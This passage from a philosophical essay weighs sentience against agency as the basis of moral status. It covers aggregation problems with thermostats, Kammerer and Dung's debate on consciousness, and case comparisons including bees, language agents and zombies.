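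Lexical views also reject simple addition, because they give some claims priority over any number of lesser ones. Many people think, for instance, that no number of mild headaches could be as bad as one person's death. On a lexical view, a person's agony could outweigh the discomfort of any number of devices.

But a series of small steps connects people to devices, such as the series from a person to a pig, a hen, a bee, a roundworm and a pair of units connected in a loop. Suppose that at each step, a thousand of the simpler beings in agony are worse than one of the more complex beings in agony. Then a million hens in agony are worse than one person in agony, and after five steps, so are a quadrillion pairs of units. To avoid this conclusion, the sentientist has to say that at some step no number of the simpler beings is enough to outweigh one of the more complex beings. Adding monkeys, mice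 and lizards to the series would make the steps smaller, but that would make this claim even harder to believe, since the beings on either side of each step would be more alike.

Some philosophers avoid a fixed line by adding up only those claims that are close enough in strength to the strongest claim on the other side. A device's discomfort might then count against a worm's, but not when a person's life is at stake. This view fits many people's judgements, but it can lead to circular choices. Suppose a pig's claim is close enough to a person's, and a bee's to a pig's, but a bee's isn't close enough to a person's. Then we should save a thousand pigs rather than one person, and a billion bees rather than a thousand pigs, but one person rather than a billion bees. If we can save only one of the three groups, each choice seems worse than another.

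The sentientist might instead reply that devices probably aren't sentient. Sebo mentions the principle of multiplying the probability that a being is sentient by the amount of experience it would have if it were. Suppose a pair of units has a 2 per cent chance of being able to suffer, and would have a billionth of a person's weight if it could. Its expected weight is then 0.02 billionths, so it takes 50 billion pairs, rather than one billion, to equal one person. These would fit in about 190 processors instead of four, so the discount raises the number required but doesn't remove the problem. A precautionary principle, on which we treat any possibly sentient being as fully sentient, would make the problem far worse.

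Relying on expected weights is odd here. The pairs are all alike, so presumably either all of them can suffer or none can. If we sacrifice a person for them, there is a 98 per cent chance that we have let her suffer for nothing. Someone who dislikes such gambles could refuse without denying that the pairs might matter. But the same caution could lead someone who thinks insects probably feel nothing to ignore them. Another option is to ignore very small probabilities, but this would again require a threshold, this time for probability.

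### What grading changes

Grading moral weight by degree of consciousness helps when few beings are involved. If we have to choose between a dog and a device that may have faint experience, we don't need to know whether the device is just above or just below the threshold for consciousness, because the dog comes first either way. But this won't reassure anyone who finds it absurd that a thermostat should matter for its own sake at all.

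When the number of beings is large, the sentientist needs to know how much weight each one has, as well as where the weights reach zero. Nobody has suggested a reason for giving a two-unit loop a billionth of a person's weight rather than a trillionth, but the choice determines whether it takes four processors or several thousand to equal the weight of one person. Grading therefore moves the arbitrariness from the line to the weights. The weights are also even harder to discover than whether a being is conscious, because they depend on how strongly it feels things.

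An agency theorist can also assign moral weight by degree. In Kagan's hierarchy, agency is one of the features that come in degrees, and he speaks of the "minimal agency" of a fly. She might consider how many goals a being has, how flexibly it pursues them, and whether it can reflect on them and change them. McCarthy's thermostat, with its single goal, would rank near the bottom. She could then give Dennett's thermostat slightly more moral weight with each improvement, without having to say which one first gave it moral status.

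She would face the same aggregation problem. If frustrating a thermostat's goal matters a billionth as much as frustrating a person's most important goal, then frustrating the goals of more than a billion thermostats is worse than frustrating that person's. She also can't claim ignorance about what is bad for thermostats, as a sentientist can about electrons, because a power cut on a winter night frustrates the goal of every electric heating thermostat in the area, even in empty houses. With enough empty houses, the reason to restore their power for the thermostats' sake could outweigh a person's need for heat.

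## Whether consciousness is the right place for the line

A sentientist may admit that she can't say exactly where consciousness begins, or how much each conscious being matters, and still insist that consciousness is the right thing to look for. Her line seems to have a rationale, unlike a 50-kilogram weight limit, because it separates beings that feel things from everything else.

We care a great deal whether a patient feels pain during an operation. When an anaesthetic works, her brain may still enter states very similar to pain, but we hardly worry about them because she doesn't feel them. François Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience* (2022), argues that this difference probably matters less than it seems to. He thinks that if the mind is a physical process, the felt state is unlikely to have a moral importance that its nearest unfelt counterpart lacks.

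### Why a physicalist might doubt the line

Physicalists think that a mind consists entirely of ordinary physical processes. But to the person who has it, a pain seems simple, directly known and quite unlike a physical process in the brain. According to Kammerer, this leaves a physicalist with two options. She can become an illusionist and say that nothing is conscious in the sense that interests sentientists, in which case consciousness can't give anything moral status. Or she can say that consciousness is a real physical process that introspection misrepresents.

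A sentientist can reject illusionism, but the other option is harder to dismiss, because anyone who expects neuroscience to discover the nature of consciousness probably holds a view of that kind. Kammerer gives two arguments against combining such a view with sentientism.

One argument starts from what the word "consciousness" refers to. If introspection misdescribes consciousness, nothing fits its description, so the word must refer to whatever process goes on in us when we judge that we are having an experience. Suppose this process is the broadcasting of information around the brain. In humans, it also takes place in the cortex and makes information available for speech. A crow may broadcast information without a cortex or the ability to talk. Whether the crow is conscious then depends on which similarities count, and Kammerer, like Papineau, thinks that nothing settles which ones do.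 We would have to decide how to use the word, and that decision shouldn't determine whether it is wrong to hurt a crow.

His other argument concerns our reasons for believing that consciousness matters so much. If you burn your hand and attend to the pain, its badness seems obvious without any moral theory. Other moral convictions have turned out to be unreliable. Most ancient Greeks, for example, seem to have found nothing wrong with slavery in itself. Our belief that pain is bad seemed safe from such mistakes because we could find the badness in our own experience. But if introspection misleads us about the nature of pain, we have less reason to trust it about pain's badness.

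This second argument takes away our special reason for being certain that pain is bad, but it doesn't show that pain isn't bad. It would still apply if the first argument failed. Suppose scientists found a single brain process that every animal clearly has or clearly lacks, and that always accompanies our reports of experience. We would still need a reason to think that this process, as the scientists describe it, matters more than a similar one.

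Kammerer compares this to religious belief. Suppose somebody thinks we should obey God because God is perfectly good, then learns that "God" is an alien running the simulation we live in. God still exists, but she no longer has her reason for obeying him.

### Aliens who are almost conscious

In *Alien subjectivity and the importance of consciousness* (2018), Geoffrey Lee raises a similar doubt by considering aliens whose inner states resemble consciousness without quite being it. Suppose, for example, that human consciousness consists in broadcasting through a single workspace, and that the aliens have several overlapping workspaces, none of which reaches the whole mind. They make plans, avoid injury and mourn their dead. They have a word for what their inner states have in common, and they are as impressed by that property as we are by consciousness.

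If consciousness requires a single workspace, consciousness sentientism denies moral status to aliens with overlapping workspaces. Their philosophers could adopt a matching rule that requires overlapping workspaces and denies moral status to us. Both rules seem to favour the kind of mind their proponents have.

The sentientist may object that there is something it is like to be us and nothing it is like to be them, so the two rules aren't on a par. A dualist can say this. But a reductive physicalist thinks that being conscious just is having a certain kind of process, so we have nothing beyond that process that the aliens lack. She could call the aliens conscious too, since they are so similar to us. But we can imagine other aliens who are a little less similar, and at some point she will have to stop calling them conscious.

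Her better reply is that a property can matter enormously without marking a deep division in nature. Physicists don't need the concept of friendship, but losing a friend is terrible. That is true, so Geoffrey Lee's kind of case doesn't refute sentientism by itself. But we can explain why friendship matters by describing what friends do for each other. The usual explanation of why consciousness matters is that we can tell from our own experience that it does, and Kammerer's second argument is against that explanation.

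The alien example also shows that this worry is limited, because the aliens are much more like us than a thermostat is. A sentientist could give moral status to conscious beings and to anything sufficiently like them, and still exclude thermostats. But she would no longer be drawing the line at consciousness, and she would have to say how much likeness is enough.

### Dung's defence

In *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, Dung defends the claim that consciousness contributes to moral status or value in its own right, and leaves open whether other things do too. He appeals to introspection and also to a comparison between patients. A patient with locked-in syndrome, who is awake but almost completely paralysed, may be unhappy, and that would be bad. We don't have the same worry about a patient in a coma. The obvious explanation is that only the first patient is conscious.

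Dung responds to the argument from indeterminacy by disputing the premise that we have no accurate description of consciousness to guide us. Type-B physicalists accept that premise, or something close to it, because they think we can learn little or nothing true about the physical nature of consciousness from our concept of it. Type-A physicalists think we understand consciousness at least partly in functional terms. We know, for instance, that someone who reports seeing an object is usually conscious of it, and that a machine that only looks up its answers in an enormous table is not conscious. We could use such beliefs to pick out a single process, much as people used "clear, odourless liquid" to pick out H<sub>2</sub>O before anyone knew any chemistry.

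Dung accepts that a few borderline cases would remain, but he thinks that ethics has such cases anyway, and that rival criteria have them too unless they base moral status on a property from fundamental physics.

Dung acknowledges that this defence fails if type-B physicalism is correct. He argues that we should reject type-B physicalism because it conflicts with two better-supported claims: that consciousness matters morally and that moral status is mostly determinate. Kammerer mentions that Brian Cutter goes further and uses indeterminacy to argue against reductive physicalism in general. Dung and Cutter both use moral claims as evidence about the nature of the mind, which is no more secure than rejecting panpsychism because we can't wrong a thermostat.

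Dung answers the other argument by saying that introspection can be wrong about some things and right about others. A physicalist thinks introspection is wrong when it makes pain seem non-physical, but she agrees that people can tell by introspection whether they are in pain. Dung counts introspective judgements about value as reliable too. Someone who thinks "whatever this is, it's really bad" isn't judging whether the experience is physical, so physicalism gives her no reason to withdraw the judgement.

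### Kammerer's reply

In *Sentientism still under threat*, Kammerer (2024) replies that Dung defends too weak a claim. He takes the dispute to be about what he calls distinctive sentientism, the view that conscious states matter in a way that their closest unconscious counterparts don't. A sexist is right that men have rights but wrong that women lack some of those rights. Similarly, conscious pain might matter a great deal, but some very similar unconscious state might matter just as much.

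Kammerer also doubts that our beliefs about consciousness could pick out a single process. He imagines meeting identical twins who are never seen together and both introduce themselves as Bob. He would believe that Bob is one person, but that belief wouldn't make "Bob" refer to only one of the twins. In humans, broadcasting always occurs together with a certain kind of brain activity, so "consciousness" could likewise fail to refer to only one of the two.

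Our intuitions don't settle which of the two candidates is right either. Ned Block imagined a nation whose people imitate the workings of a brain by sending one another messages. Many people think this nation would have no experiences of its own, which suggests that consciousness requires the right kind of brain activity. But many also think that someone would stay conscious if her neurons were gradually replaced, as Chalmers imagines, which suggests that function is enough. Kammerer points out that if our shared beliefs settled the matter, people would disagree much less about what is conscious.

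That is a good reason to doubt Dung's solution, but disagreement doesn't show that there is no answer. People once disagreed about what water was, and chemistry settled it. The same could happen with consciousness if one process turns out to explain far more than its rivals, which Kammerer considers unlikely, though not impossible.

On introspection, he argues that great certainty is easier to destroy than modest confidence. Finding one mistake in the Bible should trouble you a lot if you think every word is infallible, but hardly at all if you think only that it contains some historical truth. We also seemed to know the value of pain securely because we seemed to know pain itself directly, and physicalists deny that we do. A defender of distinctive sentientism also has to find in her pain a special badness that nothing unconscious could have, rather than just badness. Finding this special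 badness is more like having the mistaken impression that pain is non-physical than like simply recognizing that one is in pain.

The last point seems to be the strongest. I may learn that the feeling of a burn is bad by attending to it. But I can't attend to an unconscious state in the same way, so I can't learn by introspection that such a state is harmless. Any belief I have about this difference between them must come from somewhere else, such as judgements about cases.

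Those judgements still provide some evidence. Kammerer accepts that he can't say exactly how far his argument reduces our justification, and most of our moral beliefs have never been certain. A sentientist can keep her view as an ordinary moral conviction, supported by cases such as the locked-in patient. But then she can't dismiss the agency theorist's convictions, such as Kagan's about the robot child, by claiming that only hers are certain.

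### Whether moral status comes first

Dung and Kammerer both assume that we could in principle first find out what is conscious and then ask whether it matters. Gough (2024), in *Phenomenal consciousness and moral status*, suggests instead that whether a being has moral status partly determines whether it is conscious, a view he calls the moral option.

Gough's main evidence is the debate about pain in fish. Researchers on both sides largely agree that fish have a state that helps them avoid damage, changes their behaviour for a long time and responds to painkillers, but they disagree about whether this state is pain. Some of them test whether a fish will give something up to get a painkiller. This test is puzzling if pain is only a device for avoiding damage, because a fish that numbs itself is less protected. Gough thinks these researchers want to know whether the state is bad for the fish,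 so they look for the similarities to human pain that matter morally.

A fish might be conscious entirely because of its physical properties, even if moral facts determine which physical properties are relevant to consciousness. Gough compares this to teapots. Whether an object is a teapot may depend entirely on physical properties such as its shape and resistance to heat, but which properties it needs depends on how people make tea.

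This could help with Kammerer's crow. If the crow resembles us in some ways and not in others, the morally important similarities would decide whether it is conscious. The same view could also help sentientists with simple devices. Gough imagines a digital thermometer that records its own temperature readings, and so represents its own representations, as higher-order theories require. He thinks it still isn't conscious, because the device as a whole lacks morally significant features needed for consciousness. On this view, it would no longer be strange to argue that a thermostat can't be conscious because we can't wrong it.

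However, what the fish researchers are doing has a simpler explanation. People take painkillers because they are in pain, so if a fish gives something up to get one, that is some evidence that it is in pain too. Researchers may be using the test to detect a non-moral fact, and it would then be no surprise that we care about that fact.

A sentientist who accepts Gough's view also gives up a lot, because if a being's moral status helps determine whether it is conscious, consciousness can't fully explain its moral status. Gough replies that two facts may each partly explain the other, and that the teapot version of his view avoids this circularity in individual cases. But he doesn't think moral status requires consciousness, since he believes people in comas have moral status and rainforests may too. An agency theorist will want to know what gives them that status, and will notice that much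 of the evidence about fish concerns what they want and what they will give up to get it.

### Depth and width

Kammerer grants that neither of his arguments works against someone who thinks consciousness is irreducible. If dualism is true, consciousness is something extra, which a being either has or lacks, and introspection may show us what it is really like. Panpsychists can say something similar, since they think experience belongs to the basic nature of matter rather than being one complicated process among many.

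But these views also tend to ascribe consciousness most widely. Russellian panpsychists ascribe it to electrons, and Goff argues that property dualists should ascribe it even to a pillar of salt. Integrated information theory gives a definite answer for every system, so Kammerer allows that it may escape the argument from indeterminacy. He adds that it implies some very simple things are more conscious than people, and concludes that if the theory is true, consciousness is very unlikely to be the mark of moral status.

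The table shows how well each view would justify a line at consciousness, and where that line would fall.

| View | What separates conscious from unconscious things | How far consciousness extends |
|---|---|---|
| Dualism with an exact threshold | A basic difference in nature | Perhaps only to animals, but nothing explains the threshold |
| Panpsychism | Everything has, or contains things with, a basic feature of matter | At least to fundamental particles |
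| Integrated information theory | A definite kind of causal structure | To idle grids of logic gates, among other things |
| Reductive physicalism | One complex process among similar ones | Depends on the process, and may exclude all simple devices |

So a sentientist often has to choose between a line with a deep rationale and a line in a plausible place. She can have both if she adopts dualism with an exact threshold, but she would then have to accept that nothing explains the threshold.

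Even if consciousness is a basic feature of matter, she still has to explain why it gives things moral status. Electric charge is a basic feature of matter too, and nobody thinks it gives electrons moral status. Consciousness may also be deeply important, but if everything is conscious, it doesn't separate the things that matter from the things that don't.

Some panpsychists think that only certain combinations of particles form a further subject, so they do draw a line among larger things. But their rules for combination rely on properties such as cohesion or a global workspace, which are as ordinary as any a physicalist would propose. These panpsychists can answer that the rule only specifies when a new subject appears, and that the new subject is what matters.

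### Whether desire does any better

Kammerer suggests that an animal's pain is bad because the animal wants it to stop. Levy (2020), in *It might not matter very much whether insects are conscious*, similarly holds that mental states that may lack any felt quality can provide much of the basis for moral standing. Kammerer thinks neither of his arguments applies to desire. We can define desire by what it does, without relying on introspection, so there should be a fact about which creatures have desires. And if introspection misleads us about experience, that needn't affect our reasons for caring about desires.

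But "desire" may be no more determinate than "consciousness". A thermostat has desires on Stalnaker's account but arguably not on Fodor's, and other philosophers say that a desire must involve some disposition to feel pleasure. A healthy adult who wants a drink usually satisfies all of these accounts, so our ordinary use of the word may never have settled which is right. The same problem arose with Elias and Ernest. If disagreement about consciousness shows that our shared beliefs don't fix what the word refers to, disagreement about desire should show the same.

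Kammerer can stipulate a simple functional definition of desire, and then there will be a fact about what satisfies it. But that would be a decision about how to use a word, which he thought was an unsatisfactory basis for moral status. Such a definition would probably also make desire very common. He mentions the view that bacteria can, in a very basic way, value some conditions and not others.

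Kammerer's better answer is that we shouldn't expect desire to provide a single line. He describes a scale that runs from a bacterium's rough preferences to what Harry Frankfurt called caring, where a person wants something to flourish and also wants to go on wanting it. He thinks more sophisticated desires matter more. This is consistent with his demand that moral status be determinate, because a position on a scale can be definite. But he says the scale has several dimensions, so someone still has to decide how to weigh, for example, flexible pursuit of a goal against the ability to reflect on it.

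Basing moral status on desire also needs a justification. Kammerer says a thing starts to matter to a creature when the creature desires it. This sounds plausible for hunger or homesickness, which are desires we feel. Without the feeling, we may be left with something like Quinn's man who turns on radios, and it is much less obvious that satisfying his desire does him any good. Chalmers thinks a Vulcan's desires are enough to give it moral status, but he doesn't have the same intuition about a zombie's, so for him desire seems to get some of its importance from consciousness.

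Kammerer recommends removing every trace of felt quality from the concept of desire, and says that whatever reasons we have for valuing desires will survive. He is right that they will, but there may be fewer of them than he hopes. He leaves open how we should justify beliefs about value once we stop relying on how things feel. He also suspects that people first thought value was in the things around them, so that a cool drink was simply good and a predator simply bad, and that they placed it in their own pleasures and pains when they could no longer believe this. If that is how we came to place value in experience, we have a reason to doubt that it belongs there, but this doesn't show that it belongs in desires.

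## Sentience and agency compared case by case

A criterion of moral status has to give sensible results in particular cases, whatever the reason for adopting it. The thermostat objection relies on the least demanding definition of agency, which few agency theorists accept. A fairer comparison would use a minimal and a demanding definition of both sentience and agency, and apply all four to the same cases.

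### Where agency theorists draw the line

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini base their argument on language agents like those Park and colleagues placed in a simulated town called Smallville in 2023. One of these agents started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the residents, asked what activities they would like, and included their suggestions in the plan. The goal connects these conversations and explains why a party took shape, and little else does. An agency theorist can therefore exclude the thermostat by requiring beliefs and desires that explain varied behaviour better than a simpler account would. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that earthworms meet this standard, and they think self-driving cars are much less like adult humans than language agents are, but they don't say exactly where welfare begins.

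In *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, Mogensen argues that the kind of desire matters too. Suppose you leave the last slice of pizza because taking it would be rude. In one sense you did what you most wanted, since politeness motivated you more than hunger. But you gave up something you would have enjoyed, which suggests that getting what motivates us isn't always good for us. He concludes that a satisfied desire benefits someone only if it involves a positive emotion or something similar, which excludes corporations as well as thermostats.

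Requiring a capacity for emotion may not exclude everything that lacks consciousness, because emotions can apparently occur unconsciously. Mogensen cites experiments in which psychologists showed people happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. The faces affected how much of a drink thirsty people poured and drank, but not how they said they felt. Critics reply that the faces may have caused slight conscious feelings that people failed to report.

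Mogensen proposes a different threshold in *Once More, Without Feeling*. He imagines Artemis, who reflects on what is good or right, usually judges well, and acts on her judgements. She knows enough about her options, and nobody has manipulated her into having her values. He thinks these conditions are sufficient for autonomy, though they may not all be necessary. Artemis never feels joy or pain, so he thinks that nothing can benefit or harm her, but that we can still wrong her.

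He supports this with an example about people. It would be wrong to slip meat into a vegan housemate's stew, even to keep her strong enough to look after her sick mother. This is wrong because she has decided not to eat meat, a kind of decision a thermostat does not make, and her decision deserves respect whether or not the meat would do her good.

*Artificial Persons* borrows a similarly high standard for personhood from the political philosopher John Rawls, under which a person must be capable of having a sense of justice and a conception of the good. The paper argues that neither capacity requires sentience, but expresses doubt that today's AI systems have them.

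### Whether anything can benefit a being that feels nothing

In his reply to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Veit grants for the sake of argument that a being without consciousness could have knowledge and satisfied desires, but he denies that these would benefit it.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini tried to answer this objection in advance. They imagine a zombie that doesn't benefit from having its desires satisfied, and then give it a single experience, of a white visual field that never changes. It would be strange if satisfying its desires now began to benefit it. They think the same is true if the experience is a constant mild pleasure instead. So consciousness doesn't seem to be what turns satisfied desires into benefits.

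Veit agrees about the white field, since it feels neither good nor bad. He thinks the mild pleasure does create a welfare subject, but that the zombie's desires remain unconnected to that subject. He imagines instead a future AI that wants to help us and feels satisfied when it succeeds. Its success would then clearly improve its life. That seems right, but the satisfaction is an added pleasure, which nearly everyone counts as good, so the example can't show that success would have been worthless to the AI without the feeling.

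Veit has another example that avoids this difficulty. In it, you have an unconscious desire that you can never become aware of, and satisfying it brings you no pleasure. He finds it deeply counterintuitive that satisfying this desire would make your life better, because the desire is alien to you. This is a good objection to counting every desire toward welfare. But a zombie's desires aren't alien to it in the same way, since they direct its whole life and don't compete with any conscious wishes. An agency theorist could agree with Veit about your unconscious desire and still hold that satisfying the zombie's desires is good for it.

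These arguments concern welfare, so they don't directly affect the claim that Artemis deserves respect. However, Mogensen suggests that her autonomy might require consciousness. Autonomous people need justified beliefs, and seeing a snowy garden seems to justify believing that it has snowed partly because of what the experience is like. People with blindsight can guess correctly about objects they have no experience of seeing, but they don't seem justified in believing that the objects are there. If justification generally works like this, a zombie isn't fully rational and so isn't autonomous. Mogensen offers this argument tentatively, and it conflicts with many theories of justification.

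### Eight cases

In the table, thin agency is the kind a thermostat has. Demanding agency requires beliefs and desires that explain varied behaviour better than a simpler account would, but it doesn't require consciousness. An asterisk marks a verdict that can't be reached from the criterion and a description of the case without a further theory, such as a theory of consciousness, valence or belief.

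| Case | Any consciousness | Valence | Thin agency | Demanding agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Probably not* | Probably not* | Yes | No |
| Electron | Yes if panpsychism is true* | Unknown* | Probably not* | No |
| Idle grid of logic gates | Yes if integrated information theory is true* | Unknown* | No | No |
| Bacterium | Probably not* | Probably not* | Yes | Probably not* |
| Bee | Probably* | Probably* | Yes | Probably* |
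| Language agent | Disputed* | Disputed* | Yes | Yes on most theories of belief* |
| Zombie | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vulcan | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Nearly all the verdicts about sentience have an asterisk. The exceptions are the zombie and the Vulcan, because the philosophers who invented them stipulated what they feel. Thin agency settles most cases by itself because its definition already includes a simple theory of what having a goal involves. A sentientist could remove her asterisks in the same way, by defining consciousness as, say, the processing of information, but she would then have to accept that thermostats are conscious.

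Requiring agency gives clear verdicts at the two ends of the table, but the cases in between need a further standard. To decide whether a bee has beliefs, we need to know how much better an explanation that mentions beliefs must be than one that doesn't. Even the language agent is an uncertain case. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that if beliefs are whatever plays a particular role in the best scientific theory of human thought, a machine organised very differently from us might have none.

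If we used autonomy as the criterion instead, the bee would not meet it, and it would be doubtful whether the language agent did. Mogensen thinks that being a welfare subject also confers moral status, so he doesn't conclude that bees lack it.

### Width, arbitrariness and vagueness

Neither the demanding sentience criterion nor the demanding agency criterion clearly includes a thermostat, an electron, an idle grid or a bacterium. They differ over more complex cases, namely zombies, Vulcans and perhaps language agents. So thermostats are not a good reason to prefer sentience to agency. A defender of sentience would do better to argue, as Veit does, that a zombie plainly doesn't matter, although a defender of agency can cite the Vulcan in reply.

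Thin agency has the worst problem with including too much, since it definitely includes thermostats and bacteria. Consciousness of any kind would include far more if panpsychism were true, but that is very uncertain. Philosophers also disagree about which inclusions are absurd. According to Godfrey-Smith, Peter Carruthers once treated it as a fixed point that invertebrates make no direct claims on us, although he thought that they have beliefs, desires and plans. Anyone who agrees will think any criterion that includes bees is too wide.

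Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask sentientists why drawing the line at consciousness isn't arbitrary, and they consider theories of consciousness one at a time. Suppose a higher-order theory is correct, and an animal wants food and gets it but can't represent its own desires. The theory implies that the animal isn't conscious, but it is hard to see why that should stop it from benefiting from the food. If consciousness instead depends on how widely a brain shares information, it seems equally odd that an animal's welfare should depend on that. A sentientist can reply that the feeling matters, whatever process produces it, but this reply is easier for a dualist to make than for a physicalist.

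The agency theorist must also explain why varied behaviour should matter morally. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer an explanation to people who think morality exists to help agents with different goals live together. They suggest that we should provisionally treat a being as having welfare if its goals conflict with ours and political institutions could reduce the conflict. This explains why thermostats don't count, since no institution could settle a dispute with one, but the same could be said of mice. The suggestion therefore works better as a reason to include sophisticated agents than as a reason to exclude everything else.

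Vagueness doesn't give either sentience or agency much of an advantage as a basis for moral status. There is no exact point at which someone's judgements become good enough for autonomy, and sentience avoids this problem only if consciousness has a sharp boundary.

### What bumblebees reveal

The last test is detectability. For years, insects seemed to perceive a great deal but show little sign of pain. Most experiments had looked at their reactions to bodily damage, and some insect researchers said that heat would be a better test. Godfrey-Smith describes a 2022 experiment by Matilda Gibbons and colleagues in Lars Chittka's laboratory, reported in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*. Bumblebees could choose between unheated feeders and feeders hot enough to be harmful. They avoided the heated feeders less when these held a stronger sugar solution than the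 unheated ones, and the bigger the difference in sugar, the more heat they tolerated. They could also choose from memory, without having to feel the heat or taste the sugar first.

This rules out a simple reflex, which would make a bee avoid heat however good the food was. The bee seems to weigh two goals against each other, using what it remembers. That is direct evidence of a fairly demanding kind of agency. Inferring sentience requires the further claim that animals that make such trade-offs probably feel pain. This is reasonable for bees, because they have nervous systems, as we do, and people who put up with heat for a reward usually feel the heat. But a heating controller can also make trade-offs, and hardly anyone thinks it suffers.

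Godfrey-Smith also describes snails that remain unusually sensitive for some time after an electric shock. The shock changes how they respond to other things that matter to them, as if they were anxious. In another study he cites, researchers shook honeybees, which then treated ambiguous signals more pessimistically. In these cases too, researchers observe a lasting change in an animal's behavior and infer that it may feel something.

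Mogensen discusses similar evidence about fruit flies. When researchers repeatedly passed a shadow overhead, as a predator might, the flies moved and hopped more with each pass and took tens of seconds to calm down. Diazepam, which reduces anxiety in people, made flies more willing to explore open spaces. He takes these results as signs of something like emotion but leaves open whether the flies are conscious. If unconscious emotion is enough for welfare, the evidence already suggests that flies are welfare subjects, though a sentientist would still have to show that they feel something.

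Much of the evidence for sentience in animals, but not all, is directly evidence about agency. We can use anatomy and the effects of drugs to learn whether an animal's behaviour has causes like ours, and people can report pains that they don't act on. But an agency theorist usually needs fewer steps than a sentience theorist to get from an experiment to a conclusion.

Someone who bases moral status on agency has an even greater advantage with language agents. The programs in Smallville store their goals as English sentences, so on some theories of desire we can find out what they want by opening a file, while nobody knows of a file we could check to find out whether they feel anything. However, we can detect their desires this easily only if those theories are correct, and a philosopher who thinks that desires involve feelings will deny that the stored sentences are enough to show that the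 programs want anything.

### How far agency reaches beyond sentience

Godfrey-Smith explains why the same evidence so often bears on both sentience and agency. He thinks that animals acquired a point of view as they evolved into agents, since acting well requires keeping track of one's surroundings and one's own good. Nervous systems made complex action possible, and he thinks they also help explain felt experience. Agency and sentience therefore developed together and gradually, and sentience probably exists in faint forms in many animals.

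Agency seems to extend to more organisms than sentience does. In a 2019 study that Godfrey-Smith cites, researchers played the sound of a flying bee to evening primroses. The flowers produced sweeter nectar within three minutes, which probably helps them attract pollinators. They didn't respond to higher-pitched sounds. Godfrey-Smith doubts that plants feel anything, because they have no nervous system. But he thinks the primrose is pursuing its own good, as best it can, by tracking what is going on and responding, so its goal doesn't depend on an observer's interpretation.

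Some ingredients of sentience can also occur without agency. Clumps of nerve cells grown in a laboratory can produce some of the large-scale rhythms found in our brains, although they have no senses and no body to control. Godfrey-Smith thinks such rhythms are important for experience but not sufficient for it.

If he is right, the choice between the two criteria matters little for most animals but a lot for plants, microbes and machines. He rejects the common argument that a computer would have our experiences if its parts did the same jobs as our neurons. Neurons have many fine-grained effects that a replacement might not reproduce, and he sees no reason to assume that only the coarser ones matter. On his view, a program could be a sophisticated agent without being sentient.

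### Why Korsgaard and Nussbaum still require sentience

Two recent books on animals base their ethics on agency but cover only sentient animals, those that can feel pleasure and pain. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Christine Korsgaard argues that when we act, we treat our own good as worth pursuing and as something others should respect. She thinks this commits us to respecting the good of other creatures that pursue theirs. In *Justice for Animals* (2023), Martha Nussbaum argues that injustice consists in wrongfully blocking a creature's significant striving.

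It isn't clear that they can get this limit from agency alone. Korsgaard herself allows that if plants' responses differ from animal action only in degree, plants might be agents in a very elementary sense, and so have the kind of good that matters morally. Godfrey-Smith points this out, and he thinks the primrose passes her test.

Nussbaum resists more firmly. In earlier lectures she added sentience as a requirement when her view seemed to include too much. In the book she argues that striving is significant only if a creature feels drawn towards what seems good and averse to what seems bad, since otherwise it is a mere automaton. Godfrey-Smith replies that an organism could direct its behaviour at things in the world without feeling anything, and that its responses need not be more mechanical than ours.

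The requirement could still be principled if it is a separate moral claim that a creature's goals matter only if it can feel. Sentience would then determine who has moral status, and agency would help determine what we owe them. This view is coherent, but the arguments about striving can't justify its boundary, which depends on sentience.

Godfrey-Smith reaches a similar view. He says that agency doesn't matter without sentience, but that it matters a great deal among complex sentient beings, and not just because it leads to pleasure. We should respect people's choices, for example, even when we could make them happier by overruling them.

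His reason is that he sees ethics as working out reasonable ways of valuing things. Respect for autonomy developed to organise human social life, and the agency of a snail or a primrose is so unlike ours that we have little reason to extend that respect to them. Concern for welfare fits simpler animals better, and it need not extend to beings that aren't sentient. He admits that it is unsystematic to give agency so much weight in some cases and ignore it in others, but he doesn't think being systematic is all that matters.

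This explains well why a primrose's agency needn't concern us, but it is less convincing about a zombie, or about a machine with the two capacities that *Artificial Persons* requires. Both could keep promises, argue about fairness and object to our decisions, so their agency would be close to the human kind for which we developed respect for autonomy. He can exclude them only by claiming that agency doesn't matter without sentience, and the difference between plants' agency and ours doesn't support that claim.

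### Giving a thermostat the benefit of the doubt

While these disputes remain unsettled, Sebo suggests giving at least some consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of mattering morally, and priority to those more likely to matter. The uncertainty can be about facts or about morality. He thinks that only sentient beings have moral status and that plants aren't sentient, but since he might be wrong on either point, he concludes that plants deserve a little consideration too.

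We can apply this to a thermostat by multiplying the chance that a criterion is correct by the chance that the thermostat meets it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that moral status requires only consciousness of some kind, and a 2 per cent chance that thermostats are conscious. She also thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that thin agency is enough without consciousness, and a 50 per cent chance that thermostats have it. These figures are invented, but they give:

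- **Through consciousness:** 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.012, or 1.2 per cent.
- **Through thin agency:** 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01, or 1 per cent.

The two criteria can't both be correct, so we can add the results, which gives the thermostat a 2.2 per cent chance of having moral status. If a chance of one in a thousand counts as non-negligible, the thermostat deserves some consideration on the basis of either criterion alone. If the threshold is one in fifty, only the combined chance is high enough, so she would owe the thermostat some consideration only because she is unsure which view is right.

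On these figures, her doubts about consciousness add slightly more to the probability that a thermostat has moral status than her doubts about agency do, so thermostats are no longer a special problem for agency-based views. Other figures could reverse the order, so a critic of these views would have to defend particular probabilities rather than just point out that thermostats count as agents.

Giving something moral consideration needn't mean giving it much weight. In a case described by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, you can win ten dollars by pressing a button that will torture the person in a video, but there is a 90 per cent chance that the "person" is a robotic dummy. Pressing it would clearly be wrong, because torture is so bad and the prize so small. A thermostat in a cold room has a much smaller chance of mattering morally, and perhaps very little at stake if it does. Sebo warns that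 treating objects as subjects can lead us to put them ahead of beings that do matter. So we might close a window for the thermostat's sake if we had no reason to leave it open, but not if someone in the room needed fresh air.
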